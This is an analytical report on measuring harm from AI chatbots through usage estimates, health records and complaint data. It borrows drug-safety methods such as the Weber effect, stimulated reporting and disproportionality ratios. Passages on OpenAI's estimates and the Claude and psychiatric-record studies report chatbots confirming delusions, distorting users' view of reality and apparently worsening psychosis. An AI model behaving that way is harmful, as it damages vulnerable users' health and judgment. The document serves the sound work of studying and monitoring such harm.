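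By October 2025, OpenAI had estimated how often sensitive conversations occur in real use. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions. The table gives the estimates. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two percentages of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the third number is calculated the same way.

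| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added up because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

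These remain OpenAI's main public estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a newer figure of more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. If the old percentages still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Small classification errors can change the numbers a lot because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 700 people out of a million show signs of psychosis, and that a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If engineers halve the false alarm rate, the total flagged falls from about 1,630 to 1,130, a drop of 31% with no change in anyone's health. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but its post doesn't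 give the error rates. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A developer comparing two models should therefore run the same version of the classifier on both.

A person who shows signs of distress may also have already been in crisis, so those signs don't establish that the model did harm. The model's replies are more direct evidence. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of the company's own standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. But such standards are open to dispute, since clinicians judging whether particular replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

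Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used a small, fast model to remove clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one to grade the rest from "none" to "severe". They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. They also found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

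They think that last figure is probably a lower bound, because someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never come back to tell the chatbot. In tests, the first filter also missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a "moderate" conversation graded "severe" as a success, so the severe counts could still be off by a good deal.

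The random sample covers a single week and can't show a trend. Although Sharma and colleagues had access to the logs, they relied on volunteers to look for one, using conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the increase to the new models, partly because the kind of person who submits ratings may have changed.

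Some harms may not show up in any single conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can develop even when no message is overtly unsafe. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only across several conversations, and describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a user who slowly stops seeing friends would probably not trigger one.

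### What health records add

Health records cover a person's life outside the chat and don't depend on the developer. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and the misspelling "ChatGBT". PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, 11 of whom had worsening delusions. The study's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, calls these cases the tip of the iceberg in Aarhus University's *New research*. Some other patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

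A newer study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and read the notes to see what part it had played. Chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse in 28 patients (0.013% of the total), 17 of whom were in their first psychotic episode. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

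The Danish share is about 0.07%, five times the Vanderbilt share, mostly because the Danish researchers also counted other harms, such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Their 11 cases of worsened delusions come to about 0.02% of patients, much closer to the Vanderbilt share.

Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, but the similarity means little because the figures measure different things. Their Vanderbilt figure is the share of psychiatric patients with a recorded case over more than three years, while OpenAI counted possible signs among all its users in one week, whatever the cause. The Danish figure of 0.07% equals OpenAI's share of users, but that is also a coincidence.

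Health records have a reporting fraction too, because a case appears only if the patient sees a clinician and mentions the chatbot, and the clinician writes it down. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some patients admit to using one but don't disclose what they told it. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in Danish cases to staff becoming more aware of the technology. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a little over half of the study period. That could reflect the model, the growing number of users or clinicians who had started to ask. Bergson and colleagues say their study design can't establish the cause.

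Both studies found cases without relying on complaints, which is the first step in the method behind Hazell and Shakir's estimates. The second step would be to ask the patients, once they were well enough, whether they had told the developer or anyone else who collects reports what had happened. A developer could similarly invite a random sample of users to take a confidential survey about harm, then check how many of those affected had filed a report. Some users would decline, possibly the same ones who don't report harm, but the survey would still give an estimate for that model and that kind of harm.

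## When reports arrive: the Weber effect and stimulated reporting

A survey of users would estimate the reporting fraction at one moment, but the fraction changes over time. People may be more likely to report when a product is new, or after they see a warning, a television programme or a law firm's advertisement. Researchers have studied both influences on drug reports, and neither is regular enough for an analyst to remove with a standard correction.

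### Do reports peak two years after launch?

The Weber effect is named after J. C. P. Weber, who in 1984 described a two-year rise and later decline in British reports about seven anti-inflammatory painkillers. Later writers treated this as a general rule, but Weber's account was narrower. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Weber Effect* that he attributed the decline to fewer reports of mild or trivial reactions, while reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant. British guidelines at the time also called for doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, so the decline may partly reflect the end of that period.

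An American study in 2004 found the same pattern for anti-inflammatory drugs in the FDA's database. Other drugs mostly don't follow it, even within one class. *Adverse event reporting with selective serotonin-reuptake inhibitors* (2003) covers five related antidepressants. Reports about fluvoxamine fitted Weber's curve, but reports about fluoxetine peaked in the third year and again in the tenth and twelfth, and those about paroxetine and sertraline increased five to eight years after launch. The researchers suggest that reports peak a year or two after regulators approve a drug for a new use.

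Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues carried out the largest of these tests. They counted 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2010, following each drug for up to four years. On average, reports increased for about three quarters after approval and then stayed roughly level for the next 13. Of the 42 drugs with enough data, 20 had a clear trend between the eighth and sixteenth quarters, but reports fell for only six of those 20. Chhabra and colleagues also found no Weber effect in five years of reports on drugs approved in 2006.

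The team had a commercial interest in this result. AdverseEvents, Inc. paid for the whole study and employed four of its five authors. According to Fierce Pharma's *side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace*, the company analyses FDA reports for insurers, health systems and drug makers. Its chief executive, Brian Overstreet, co-wrote the study and complained that people had accepted "as dogma that the data can't be used". In its press release, *Adverseevents Debunks Previously Accepted Limitation in the Use of Faers Data*, the company presented the study as a reason to trust the database.

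The study also fails to adjust its report counts for how many people took each drug. The whole database had more than twice as many reports in 2010 as in 2006, so a drug whose count stayed level made up a shrinking share of the total.

Researchers with no stake in selling the data have reached similar conclusions. In *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), two of whom worked for a drug manufacturer, followed 15 drugs, nearly all for cancer, for five years each. They sorted 50,630 reports into five patterns, none of which matched the one Weber described. Reports for ixabepilone came closest, peaking in the second year, falling for two years and then rising slightly. For four drugs, reports increased every year, and for two others they fell in the second year, when Weber's rule predicts a peak.

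Arora and colleagues also estimated reports per thousand units sold for seven of the drugs. This rate peaked in the second year for only one drug and declined that year for most, because sales grew faster than reports. The sales figures are rough estimates, calculated by dividing each drug's revenue by a list price. McAdams, Governale and colleagues (2008), an FDA team, had better data for four blood-pressure drugs. In *Identifying patterns of adverse event reporting*, they divided reports by the number of prescriptions pharmacies dispensed. The raw counts showed no clear pattern. But for all four drugs, reports of serious events per prescription were highest in the first year and then fell steadily, as did reports that patients and health workers sent straight to the FDA.

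Such a fall could happen because doctors lose interest in reporting familiar reactions. Patients who react badly also stop taking the drug, so those who remain tolerate it better than the people who first tried it. The raw count may also fall simply because patients switch to other treatments, as may have happened with nusinersen, the only spinal muscular atrophy drug that fitted Weber's curve in *Diverging Safety Signals*.

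Some researchers still use the term "Weber effect" loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical Weber effect pattern" in reports from 2004 to 2023, but those reports peaked in 2019, about 15 years in. If any rise followed by a fall counts as a Weber effect, the term doesn't explain why reporting changed.

It still makes sense to compare products at the same age and by reports per user. A developer that compares a new model's first month with an old model's latest month may mistake an effect of newness for a fault in the new model. The figures below are invented.

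| Model and period | Complaints | Users | Complaints per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, first month | 900 | 30 million | 30 |
| Old model, latest month | 400 | 20 million | 20 |
| Old model, first month | 800 | 16 million | 50 |

The new model looks worse than the old one does now, but better than the old one did when it was new. A developer should compare serious and minor complaints separately, because the decline Weber found came from the minor ones. The developer should also count time since release in days or weeks instead of quarters, because a chatbot can get all its users overnight, while doctors adopt a new drug slowly.

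Matching the ages doesn't remove every difference, because people may have become more willing to report between the two launches. According to *Serious adverse drug events reported to the Food and Drug Administration, 1998-2005* (2007), serious events reported in the United States rose 2.6-fold in those years, four times faster than the number of outpatient prescriptions. A drug launched in 2005 would have looked worse than one launched in 1998 even if both were equally safe.

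### Do official warnings bring in more reports?

Several studies of particular drugs have found stimulated reporting, which is reporting prompted by publicity or a warning. After the FDA issued an alert about cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that can destroy muscle tissue, reports of that reaction also rose for other drugs in the same class. In Italy, three out of four regulatory warnings led to more reports. But researchers who choose to study a drug because its reports jumped will find a jump.

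*Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) looked at 100 drugs about which the FDA had issued an alert. It compared the number of reports in the two quarters before each alert with the number in the two quarters after, then did the same with four quarters on each side. Because reports about a drug may be rising anyway, it also made these comparisons around a sham alert dated five quarters before the real one. If alerts stimulate reports, the rise should be larger after the real alert.

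Only 43 of the 100 drugs had been on sale long enough to have a sham date, though the paper's abstract gives some of the results as if they covered all 100. The researchers also counted reports of the particular effect mentioned in each alert, for 61 drug-effect pairs. In the table, "rose" means an increase of at least 1%.

| Reports counted | Quarters on each side | Rose after real alert | Rose after sham alert | Median change, real | Median change, sham |
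|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports about the drug | 2 | 21 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 1% | 9% |
| All reports about the drug | 4 | 24 of 43 | 28 of 43 | 5% | 30% |
| Reports of the effect in the alert | 2 | 26 of 61 | 25 of 61 | −3% | 0% |
| Reports of the effect in the alert | 4 | 30 of 61 | 49 of 61 | −4.8% | 59.3% |

Large increases were also no more common after real alerts than after sham ones. Over two quarters, reports rose by at least half for seven of the 43 drugs after the real alert, and for seven after the sham one. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that alerts don't substantially affect most reporting. AdverseEvents paid for this study too, and again the result made the company's data look more reliable.

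Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what stimulated reporting would produce. The design may explain this, because with five quarters between the sham date and the real alert, the four quarters after the sham date are also the four quarters before the alert. If reports of an effect climbed during that year, they would show a large rise after the sham date and already be high when the real alert came. Such a climb may have prompted some of the alerts, 20 of which mentioned cases from after the drug went on sale. The drugs were also newer at the sham date, and reports tend to grow while a drug is new.

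The researchers had no prescription figures, so they couldn't tell whether an alert also reduced use of the drug. Suppose a warning persuades 30% of patients to stop and makes the rest 40% more likely to report a reaction. The number of reports would then be 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 of what it was before, almost the same despite the large change in reporting behaviour.

### How an average hides a spike

The median change can be near zero even when reports about a few drugs rise sharply. If reports about nine drugs barely move and reports about a tenth rise by 1,000%, the median change is about zero, but the mean is about 100%. In the supplement to *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues list the largest increases. After an FDA notice about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour rose by 1,022% within two quarters, to about 11 times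 their earlier number. Reports of anger and aggression rose by 685%. For a hormonal contraceptive, reports of blood clots rose by 177% over two quarters and by 448% over four.

The researchers looked for a feature that would predict which alerts have such effects, but neither the type of drug nor the subject of the alert did, partly because results varied so much within each group. For the four diabetes drugs with alerts about pancreatitis, reports rose by 190% on average, with a standard deviation of 193 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume from the median that its own announcement will leave complaints unchanged.

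Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting*, studied 16 FDA warnings from 2010 to 2015. They chose warnings that came before any similar warning in Australia, Canada or Britain, so that earlier foreign publicity would not affect the result. For each drug, they compared the eight quarters before the warning with the four after it, leaving out the quarter in which the FDA issued it. They checked whether the effect named in the warning made up a larger share of the drug's reports than before, rather than counting all reports.

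The odds that a report mentioned the effect at least doubled after four warnings and rose by a smaller but statistically significant amount after three more. They did not change significantly after seven, and the researchers could not assess the other two. Moore and colleagues describe this as no consistent pattern, in agreement with the sham-alert study, but the odds did rise significantly after half of the 14 warnings they could assess. They used no sham dates, so some of those increases may have begun before the warning.

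The way regulators publicise a concern probably matters. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) examined 11 medicines that European regulators had put on a public list for closer monitoring. None showed an immediate jump in reports when it joined the list, but the study found a gradual increase afterwards. Television can have a much faster effect. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that monthly reports about one antidepressant in New Zealand averaged 6 before any coverage and 79 while television items were running.

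### Lawsuits and the people who advertise for them

American law firms advertise on television for people who may have been injured by a drug. Manufacturers facing lawsuits have argued in court that these advertisements, rather than the drug, account for a rise in reports. Tippett and Chen, in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, tested this with 53,765 advertisement broadcasts between June 2015 and June 2016. They matched the advertisements to 412,901 FDA reports about 28 groups of drugs, then estimated how the weekly number of reports depended on the previous week's advertising, Google searches, news coverage and FDA safety actions.

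Tippett and Chen found no significant relationship between advertising and the number of reports. Their estimates imply about 19% more reports in the week after an FDA action and about 9% more after news coverage. More Google searches were also associated with more reports. Because advertising might work by sending people to Google, they repeated the analysis without the searches, and advertising still had no significant effect. Results were similar when they allowed for longer delays of up to four weeks.

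They suggest several reasons. Viewers may distrust medical information from lawyers. Nobody has to file an FDA report to sue, and lawyers may not want clients to say anything the other side could use against them. Some viewers may believe the number on the screen belongs to a government agency, and so think they have filed a report when they have only called a law firm.

The study doesn't rule out slower effects. It covers a single year, and many of the advertisements concerned risks that were already well known. According to Moore and colleagues, lawsuit-related reports usually arrive months or years later. Pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, became the subject of more than 10,000 lawsuits over bladder cancer, but only two of the reports in the year after the FDA's warning carried a litigation code. An analysis limited to lags of a few weeks would miss most of the reports that came later. In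 Tippett and Chen's own data, lawyers' reports about testosterone arrived in bursts many weeks after advertising peaked.

Lawyers sent 6% of all the reports in the study, but their share was 0.6% for the median drug group and 68% for testosterone. The same unevenness helps explain an exchange in the journal *Drug Safety*, which Brennan (2019) describes in *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*. One team had examined two drugs involved in well-known lawsuits and found that lawyers' reports did not meaningfully distort the known signals for the drugs' other side effects.

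Two FDA officials, Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan, replied with figures for the whole database. They applied the kind of statistical screening the agency uses, once with litigation-related reports and once without them. Of the 209,198 signals found in either run, 90% were in both. About 4% appeared only after the litigation reports were removed, including many signals of kidney failure. For metoclopramide, a drug for stomach problems, 65% of 27,918 reports came from litigation. The officials warned that advocacy groups and company-sponsored programmes can also have significant effects.

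The two findings are compatible, because lawsuits have little effect on the reports for most drugs but overwhelm the data for a few, and a study of two drugs could easily miss the worst cases. A flood of reports about one effect can also hide another in the ratios used for screening. The officials' remedy is simple for AI developers to copy. If a developer's form asks whether a law firm or user group prompted the complaint, the developer can run each analysis with and without those complaints.

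### What publicity can bring to light

Tippett and Chen observe that publicity matters most when someone compares a heavily publicised drug with one nobody has heard of. For a single drug, publicity may explain the timing of the reports, but it is no reason to think the reactions are invented.

The antidepressant paroxetine, which GlaxoSmithKline sold in Britain as Seroxat, is the classic example of publicity stimulating reports. British patients could not yet report drug reactions directly to the regulator when the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast "The Secrets of Seroxat" in October 2002. Thousands of viewers contacted the BBC, and a second programme in 2003 drew on their accounts. Charles Medawar, Andrew Herxheimer and colleagues analysed well over a thousand emails. Many described severe trouble when the writers tried to stop taking the drug, including sensations like electric shocks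 in the head. Some linked suicidal or violent impulses to a change in dose.

Regulators later accepted important parts of this. In June 2003 they advised British doctors not to prescribe paroxetine to people under 18 with depression, and in December 2004 an official expert group concluded that withdrawal reactions seemed more common with paroxetine than with most similar drugs. But the advice about under-18s was based on the manufacturer's clinical trials, not on the emails. The emails described withdrawal in the patients' own words and showed that many people had similar experiences, but they couldn't show how common withdrawal was, since viewers who had stopped without difficulty had little reason to write.

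For varenicline, by contrast, EAGLES, a randomised trial of about 8,000 smokers published in 2016, found no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects compared with a placebo. The FDA removed its most prominent warning about these effects later that year. Both drugs had drawn many detailed and distressing reports after publicity, and a regulator could not have judged from the number of reports which concern later evidence would support.

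### How to date a surge of complaints about a model

A developer can at least find out what happened before a surge of complaints. The first step is a timeline of every model change, including each stage of a gradual release, and of news stories, campaigns, petitions and lawsuits. The timeline should also include changes to the reporting process. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* traces a rise in German reports about drugs for attention deficit disorder in 2017 and 2018 mainly to new rules that required companies to forward non-serious cases. Reports may have fallen later because people's attention shifted to Covid vaccines. Neither the rise nor the fall necessarily had anything to do with the drugs.

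Next, the developer should sort the complaints by when the effect began as well as when they arrived. In this invented example, an update comes out at the start of week 3 and a television programme criticises it at the start of week 5.

| Week | Event | Complaints received about updated model | Same complaints by week the effect began | Complaints received about unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
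| Before week 1 | | not counted | 60 | not counted |
| 1 | | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| 2 | | 42 | 43 | 31 |
| 3 | Update | 60 | 230 | 30 |
| 4 | | 66 | 130 | 32 |
| 5 | Television programme | 300 | 100 | 75 |
| 6 | | 180 | 80 | 50 |

The programme seems to have prompted people to report something they had already noticed. Complaints peak in week 5, but most of the people who wrote in that week and the next said their trouble had begun earlier, and the largest group dated it to the week of the update. If the effects had mostly begun in week 5, the programme would be a likelier explanation, perhaps through a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces real symptoms. The update can't have caused the effects described in 148 of the complaints, because they began before week 3.

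People often misremember dates, and a programme that mentions the date of an update may lead viewers to believe their troubles began then. If users consent, the developer can check the date against their conversations, in which someone may have mentioned sleeping badly weeks earlier. The developer can also look at complaints that arrived before the programme, which it could not have influenced. In the example, complaints rose 54% before any television coverage, from 82 in weeks 1 and 2 to 126 in weeks 3 and 4.

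When complaints are sorted by when the effect began, recent weeks always seem to have fewer, because some of the people affected have not written yet. One solution is to count only complaints that arrive within a fixed time after the effect began. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* uses a two-week limit to compare the first six months after a drug's launch, when company representatives regularly visit doctors to ask about reactions, with the next six. A developer could apply the same limit before and after a news story, but would have to wait two weeks before judging the latest figures.

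Complaints may also arrive in batches. Moore and colleagues could not assess one warning about varenicline because thousands of the manufacturer's reports had unusable dates. In one quarter before that warning, the FDA had received 26,000 reports of earlier events that had not reached the database properly. A user group that collects testimonies for two months and submits them all at once would create a similar spike. The group should include the date each person wrote their account.

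Sham dates show whether a rise is unusual. The developer picks, say, 20 dates from earlier months when it changed nothing and no news broke, and measures how much complaints changed from the two weeks before each date to the two weeks after. If complaints rose by 54% or more around eight of them, the rise after the update is ordinary. If none of the 20 shows a rise that large, and the dates are otherwise comparable, the probability that the real date would rank first by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The periods shouldn't overlap with each other or with the weeks around the update. Such overlap was the weakness of the sham dates in *Stimulated Reporting*. The number of users should also be fairly steady across the periods; otherwise, the developer should compare complaints per user.

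The developer can also check complaints about a model it didn't change. In the example, these stayed level in weeks 3 and 4, so the early rise in complaints about the updated model probably didn't come from a general change in users' mood or from a new form. After the programme, complaints about the unchanged model more than doubled, from 32 to 75, so some of the surge in complaints about the updated model must also be due to publicity. Complaints about the updated model rose about four and a half times, but the developer can't treat the difference as a measure of harm, because the programme named that model and would have stimulated complaints about it more strongly.

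Publicity about an update can affect reports about other models, just as the cerivastatin alert affected reports about other cholesterol drugs, so the choice of comparison model matters. Unhappy users will also file some complaints about a model with a similar name, or one they switched to after the update. A better comparison model has similar users and the same reporting form, and was not in the news story. The developer should choose it before looking at the figures.

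## Notoriety bias and the ratios used to detect a safety signal

Notoriety bias occurs when people already suspect a product of causing a particular effect, so they report that effect more readily than the product's other effects or the same effect from other products. This raises the effect's share of the product's reports. The statistics that drug regulators use for screening compare such shares, so notoriety bias can produce an alarming result even when a product is no more harmful than before. A general rise in reports largely cancels out. If publicity makes people twice as likely to report every kind of trouble with a model, complaints double but the share about each effect stays the same.

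### The two-by-two table

To look for disproportionality, analysts sort all the reports in a database into four groups. For complaints about AI models, the table would look like this, with each letter standing for a number of complaints:

| | Effect E | All other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | *a* | *b* |
| All other models | *c* | *d* |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) takes the odds that a complaint about model X concerns effect E and divides them by the same odds for all other models:

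ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc*

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares shares instead of odds:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

Both ratios equal 1 if E is as common in complaints about X as in complaints about the other models. When E makes up a small share of complaints, the two ratios are nearly the same.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) give the usual thresholds in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. An ROR passes if it rests on at least three reports and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 1. Analysts find the ends of that interval by multiplying and dividing the ROR by *e* raised to the power 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*). A PRR passes if it is at least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from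 chance) of at least 4. Cutroneo and colleagues use the term "signal of disproportionate reporting" for a result that passes. It becomes a safety signal only after someone has checked that the suspected effect is new and reviewed the reports behind it.

Researchers at the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala use another measure, the information component. It compares the observed number of complaints about X that concern E with the number expected if E made up the same share of X's complaints as it does of the whole database. The scale is logarithmic, so 0 means the two numbers match, 1 means about twice as many complaints as expected, and 2 means about four times as many. When the numbers are small, the calculation pulls the result towards 0 so that one or two stray complaints don't produce a high value. A result usually passes if the lower end of its uncertainty interval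 is above 0.

### Why the ratios need no denominator

The number of users cancels out of these ratios. By the same formula as for drug reports, *a* is about *N* × *p* × *f*, where *N* is the number of users of model X, *p* is the share who suffer effect E, and *f* is the reporting fraction for E. If *q* and *g* are the share and the reporting fraction for all other effects, *b* is about *N* × *q* × *g*. Dividing *a* by *b* leaves *pf*/*qg*. The user count cancels from *c*/*d* in the same way. The information component also compares X's complaints with one another, so calculating it doesn't require a user count either.

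The ratio still contains the reporting fractions, but some differences between them cancel too. If X's users are three times as willing as other people to report any effect, *f* and *g* both triple and the ratio stays the same. If people report E twice as readily as other effects whichever model they use, the doubling appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels. A special readiness to report E about X doesn't cancel, because it raises only *f*.

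The ratio also depends on *q*, the frequency of everything else that goes wrong. A model that doubled every kind of harm would still have an ROR of 1.0, while a model with few other faults could have a high ROR even for a rare effect. For this reason, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the ratios to compare the safety of two drugs.

Without a denominator, analysts have to assume that the people behind the two rows of the table were about equally likely to suffer the effect anyway. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this is false. It uses almost 40 million reports from VigiBase, the WHO's global database, with suspected duplicates removed. There were 36 reports of stunted growth after polio vaccination, against 11 expected. But the vaccine goes mainly to small children, the same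 group in which doctors notice stunted growth. Among children from 28 days to 2 years old, there were 34 reports against 31 expected, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These ratios can also miss a signal. Finasteride, a drug for hair loss and enlarged prostates, had 59 reports of breast cancer in the whole database against 47 expected, which was not a significant excess. But most people who take it are men, who rarely get breast cancer. Among men alone, there were 47 reports against one expected. Including women in the comparison had hidden this excess, though studies of patient registries conflict on whether finasteride is the cause.

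The users of different chatbots differ at least as much. People who choose a companion app may be lonelier than people who use a coding assistant, so loneliness could account for a larger share of complaints about the companion app even if the app makes nobody lonelier.

### How a campaign can create a signal

In an invented database where effect E is poor sleep, model X has 20 complaints about E and 980 about other things, while all the other models together have 200 and 9,800. E makes up 2% of the complaints both for model X and for the other models. A user group then asks its members to report that model X has ruined their sleep, and 180 of them do.

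| | E, model X | Other effects, model X | E, other models | Other effects, other models | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 20 | 980 | 200 | 9,800 | 1.0 |
| After the campaign | 200 | 980 | 200 | 9,800 | 10.0 |

The ROR rises from 1.0 to 10 and the PRR to about 8.5, though nothing about the model has changed. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR, now 8.1 to 12.3, looks very convincing, but it accounts only for chance and assumes that people decided to report independently of one another, so it doesn't account for a group asking them to report.

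A much smaller campaign would also have set off an alert. Ten extra complaints would raise the ROR to 1.5 and the lower end of its confidence interval to just above 1. Twenty-one would raise the PRR to its threshold of 2. A developer that screens complaints by these rules should therefore expect that a modest online community can set off an alert about almost any effect it chooses.

All 180 people may have slept badly, but the database can't show whether the same share of other models' users also slept badly and didn't write in, because nobody asked them to.

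### How the same campaign can hide one

The campaign about X also affects the results for other models. Model Y has 40 complaints about poor sleep and 960 about other things. Its comparison group, which includes X, starts with 200 complaints about poor sleep and 9,800 about other things.

| | E, model Y | Other effects, model Y | E, other models | Other effects, other models | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
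| Before the campaign | 40 | 960 | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0 |
| After the campaign | 40 | 960 | 380 | 9,800 | 1.1 |

After the campaign, the interval for Y fell from 1.4–2.9 to 0.8–1.5, so it no longer passed the usual threshold. Y's users complained exactly as much as before, but reports of poor sleep had become so common in the comparison group that Y no longer stood out. Pharmacologists call this masking. *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals* (Pariente, Didailler and colleagues, 2010) calls it competition bias and tests for it in French reports of bleeding, headache, hepatitis and other common reactions.

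A surge of complaints about one effect can also weaken the evidence for X's other effects. If X had 40 complaints about some other effect, with an ROR of 2.0, the 180 sleep complaints would reduce that ratio to 1.7 by adding to X's complaints about everything else. And if 10,000 people complained about the price of a third model, the comparison group would contain 19,800 complaints about things other than sleep, instead of 9,800. X's original ROR for poor sleep would double to 2.0 with no new complaints about X or about sleep.

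Masking can last for years in real databases. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and account for 43% of the reports of it in VigiBase. Fusaroli and colleagues checked when the antidepressant venlafaxine, on the American market since 1993, would have produced a signal for the same reaction. In the full database, the signal appeared only in 2010. In 2003 there were 15 reports against 23 expected. When the researchers removed the rhabdomyolysis reports that involved statins, the 2003 figures became 14 reports against 6 expected, enough for a signal seven years earlier.

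*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured how strong the effect can get. A few groups of drugs, including an antiretroviral that was the subject of lawsuits, dominate American reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. The study's 34 control drugs had no known link to the condition and should have had RORs near 1, but their median was 0.16. Removing reports about the antiretrovirals and certain bone drugs, which accounted for 58% of all the cases, raised the median to 0.38, still far below 1.

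Such severe masking may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that masking is generally uncommon in large databases and mainly hides effects that people rarely report. This is less reassuring for an AI developer, because its database may cover only a handful of models and one campaign could supply most of the complaints about an unusual effect.

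### What happened after real safety alerts

Researchers in Bordeaux, led by Pariente, compared reports in the French national database from before and after four safety alerts. The alerts concerned heart valve disease with pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease; tuberculosis with infliximab, which suppresses the immune system; strokes with newer antipsychotics; and rhabdomyolysis with statins, an alert that followed the manufacturer's withdrawal of cerivastatin. The statin figures below exclude cerivastatin.

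| Drug and effect | Reports before | Reports after | ROR before | ROR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pergolide, heart valve disease | 0 | 63 | none | 9,400 |
| Other statins, rhabdomyolysis | 25 | 63 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Infliximab, tuberculosis | 2 | 7 | 1,500 | 430 |
| Newer antipsychotics, stroke | 1 | 16 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Reports increased in all four cases, but the ratio for infliximab fell. That fall means little because there were so few reports that the interval around the ratio before the alert ran from 130 to 18,000. Five of the 63 pergolide cases had happened before the alert, so the alert had prompted people to report old cases as well as new ones. Stroke reports for the antipsychotics rose from far below the expected number to about the expected number. When the researchers excluded cases involving anticoagulants, the ratio after the alert was 2.0, enough to pass the usual threshold.

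An alert can also prompt doctors to look for an effect they had been missing, so some of the new reports may reflect better diagnosis. Statins do cause the reaction, so the rise in reports doesn't show that it was imaginary.

Publicity alone seems to explain the rise in reports of autism after the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one such report. In 1999 there were 42, against 0.4 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues attribute the jump to a fraudulent paper, later retracted, and the attention it attracted. Reports of autism also became disproportionate for other vaccines, although none of them causes autism.

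These are famous cases, and less famous alerts may have little effect. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* (Ravindra Reddy, K Viswam and colleagues, 2019) examined 31 drugs for which the FDA had issued an alert or changed the label, comparing the four quarters before with the four quarters after. Reports increased for 11 drugs and fell or stayed the same for 20. The ROR rose for 14 and fell for 17, and neither change was statistically significant overall.

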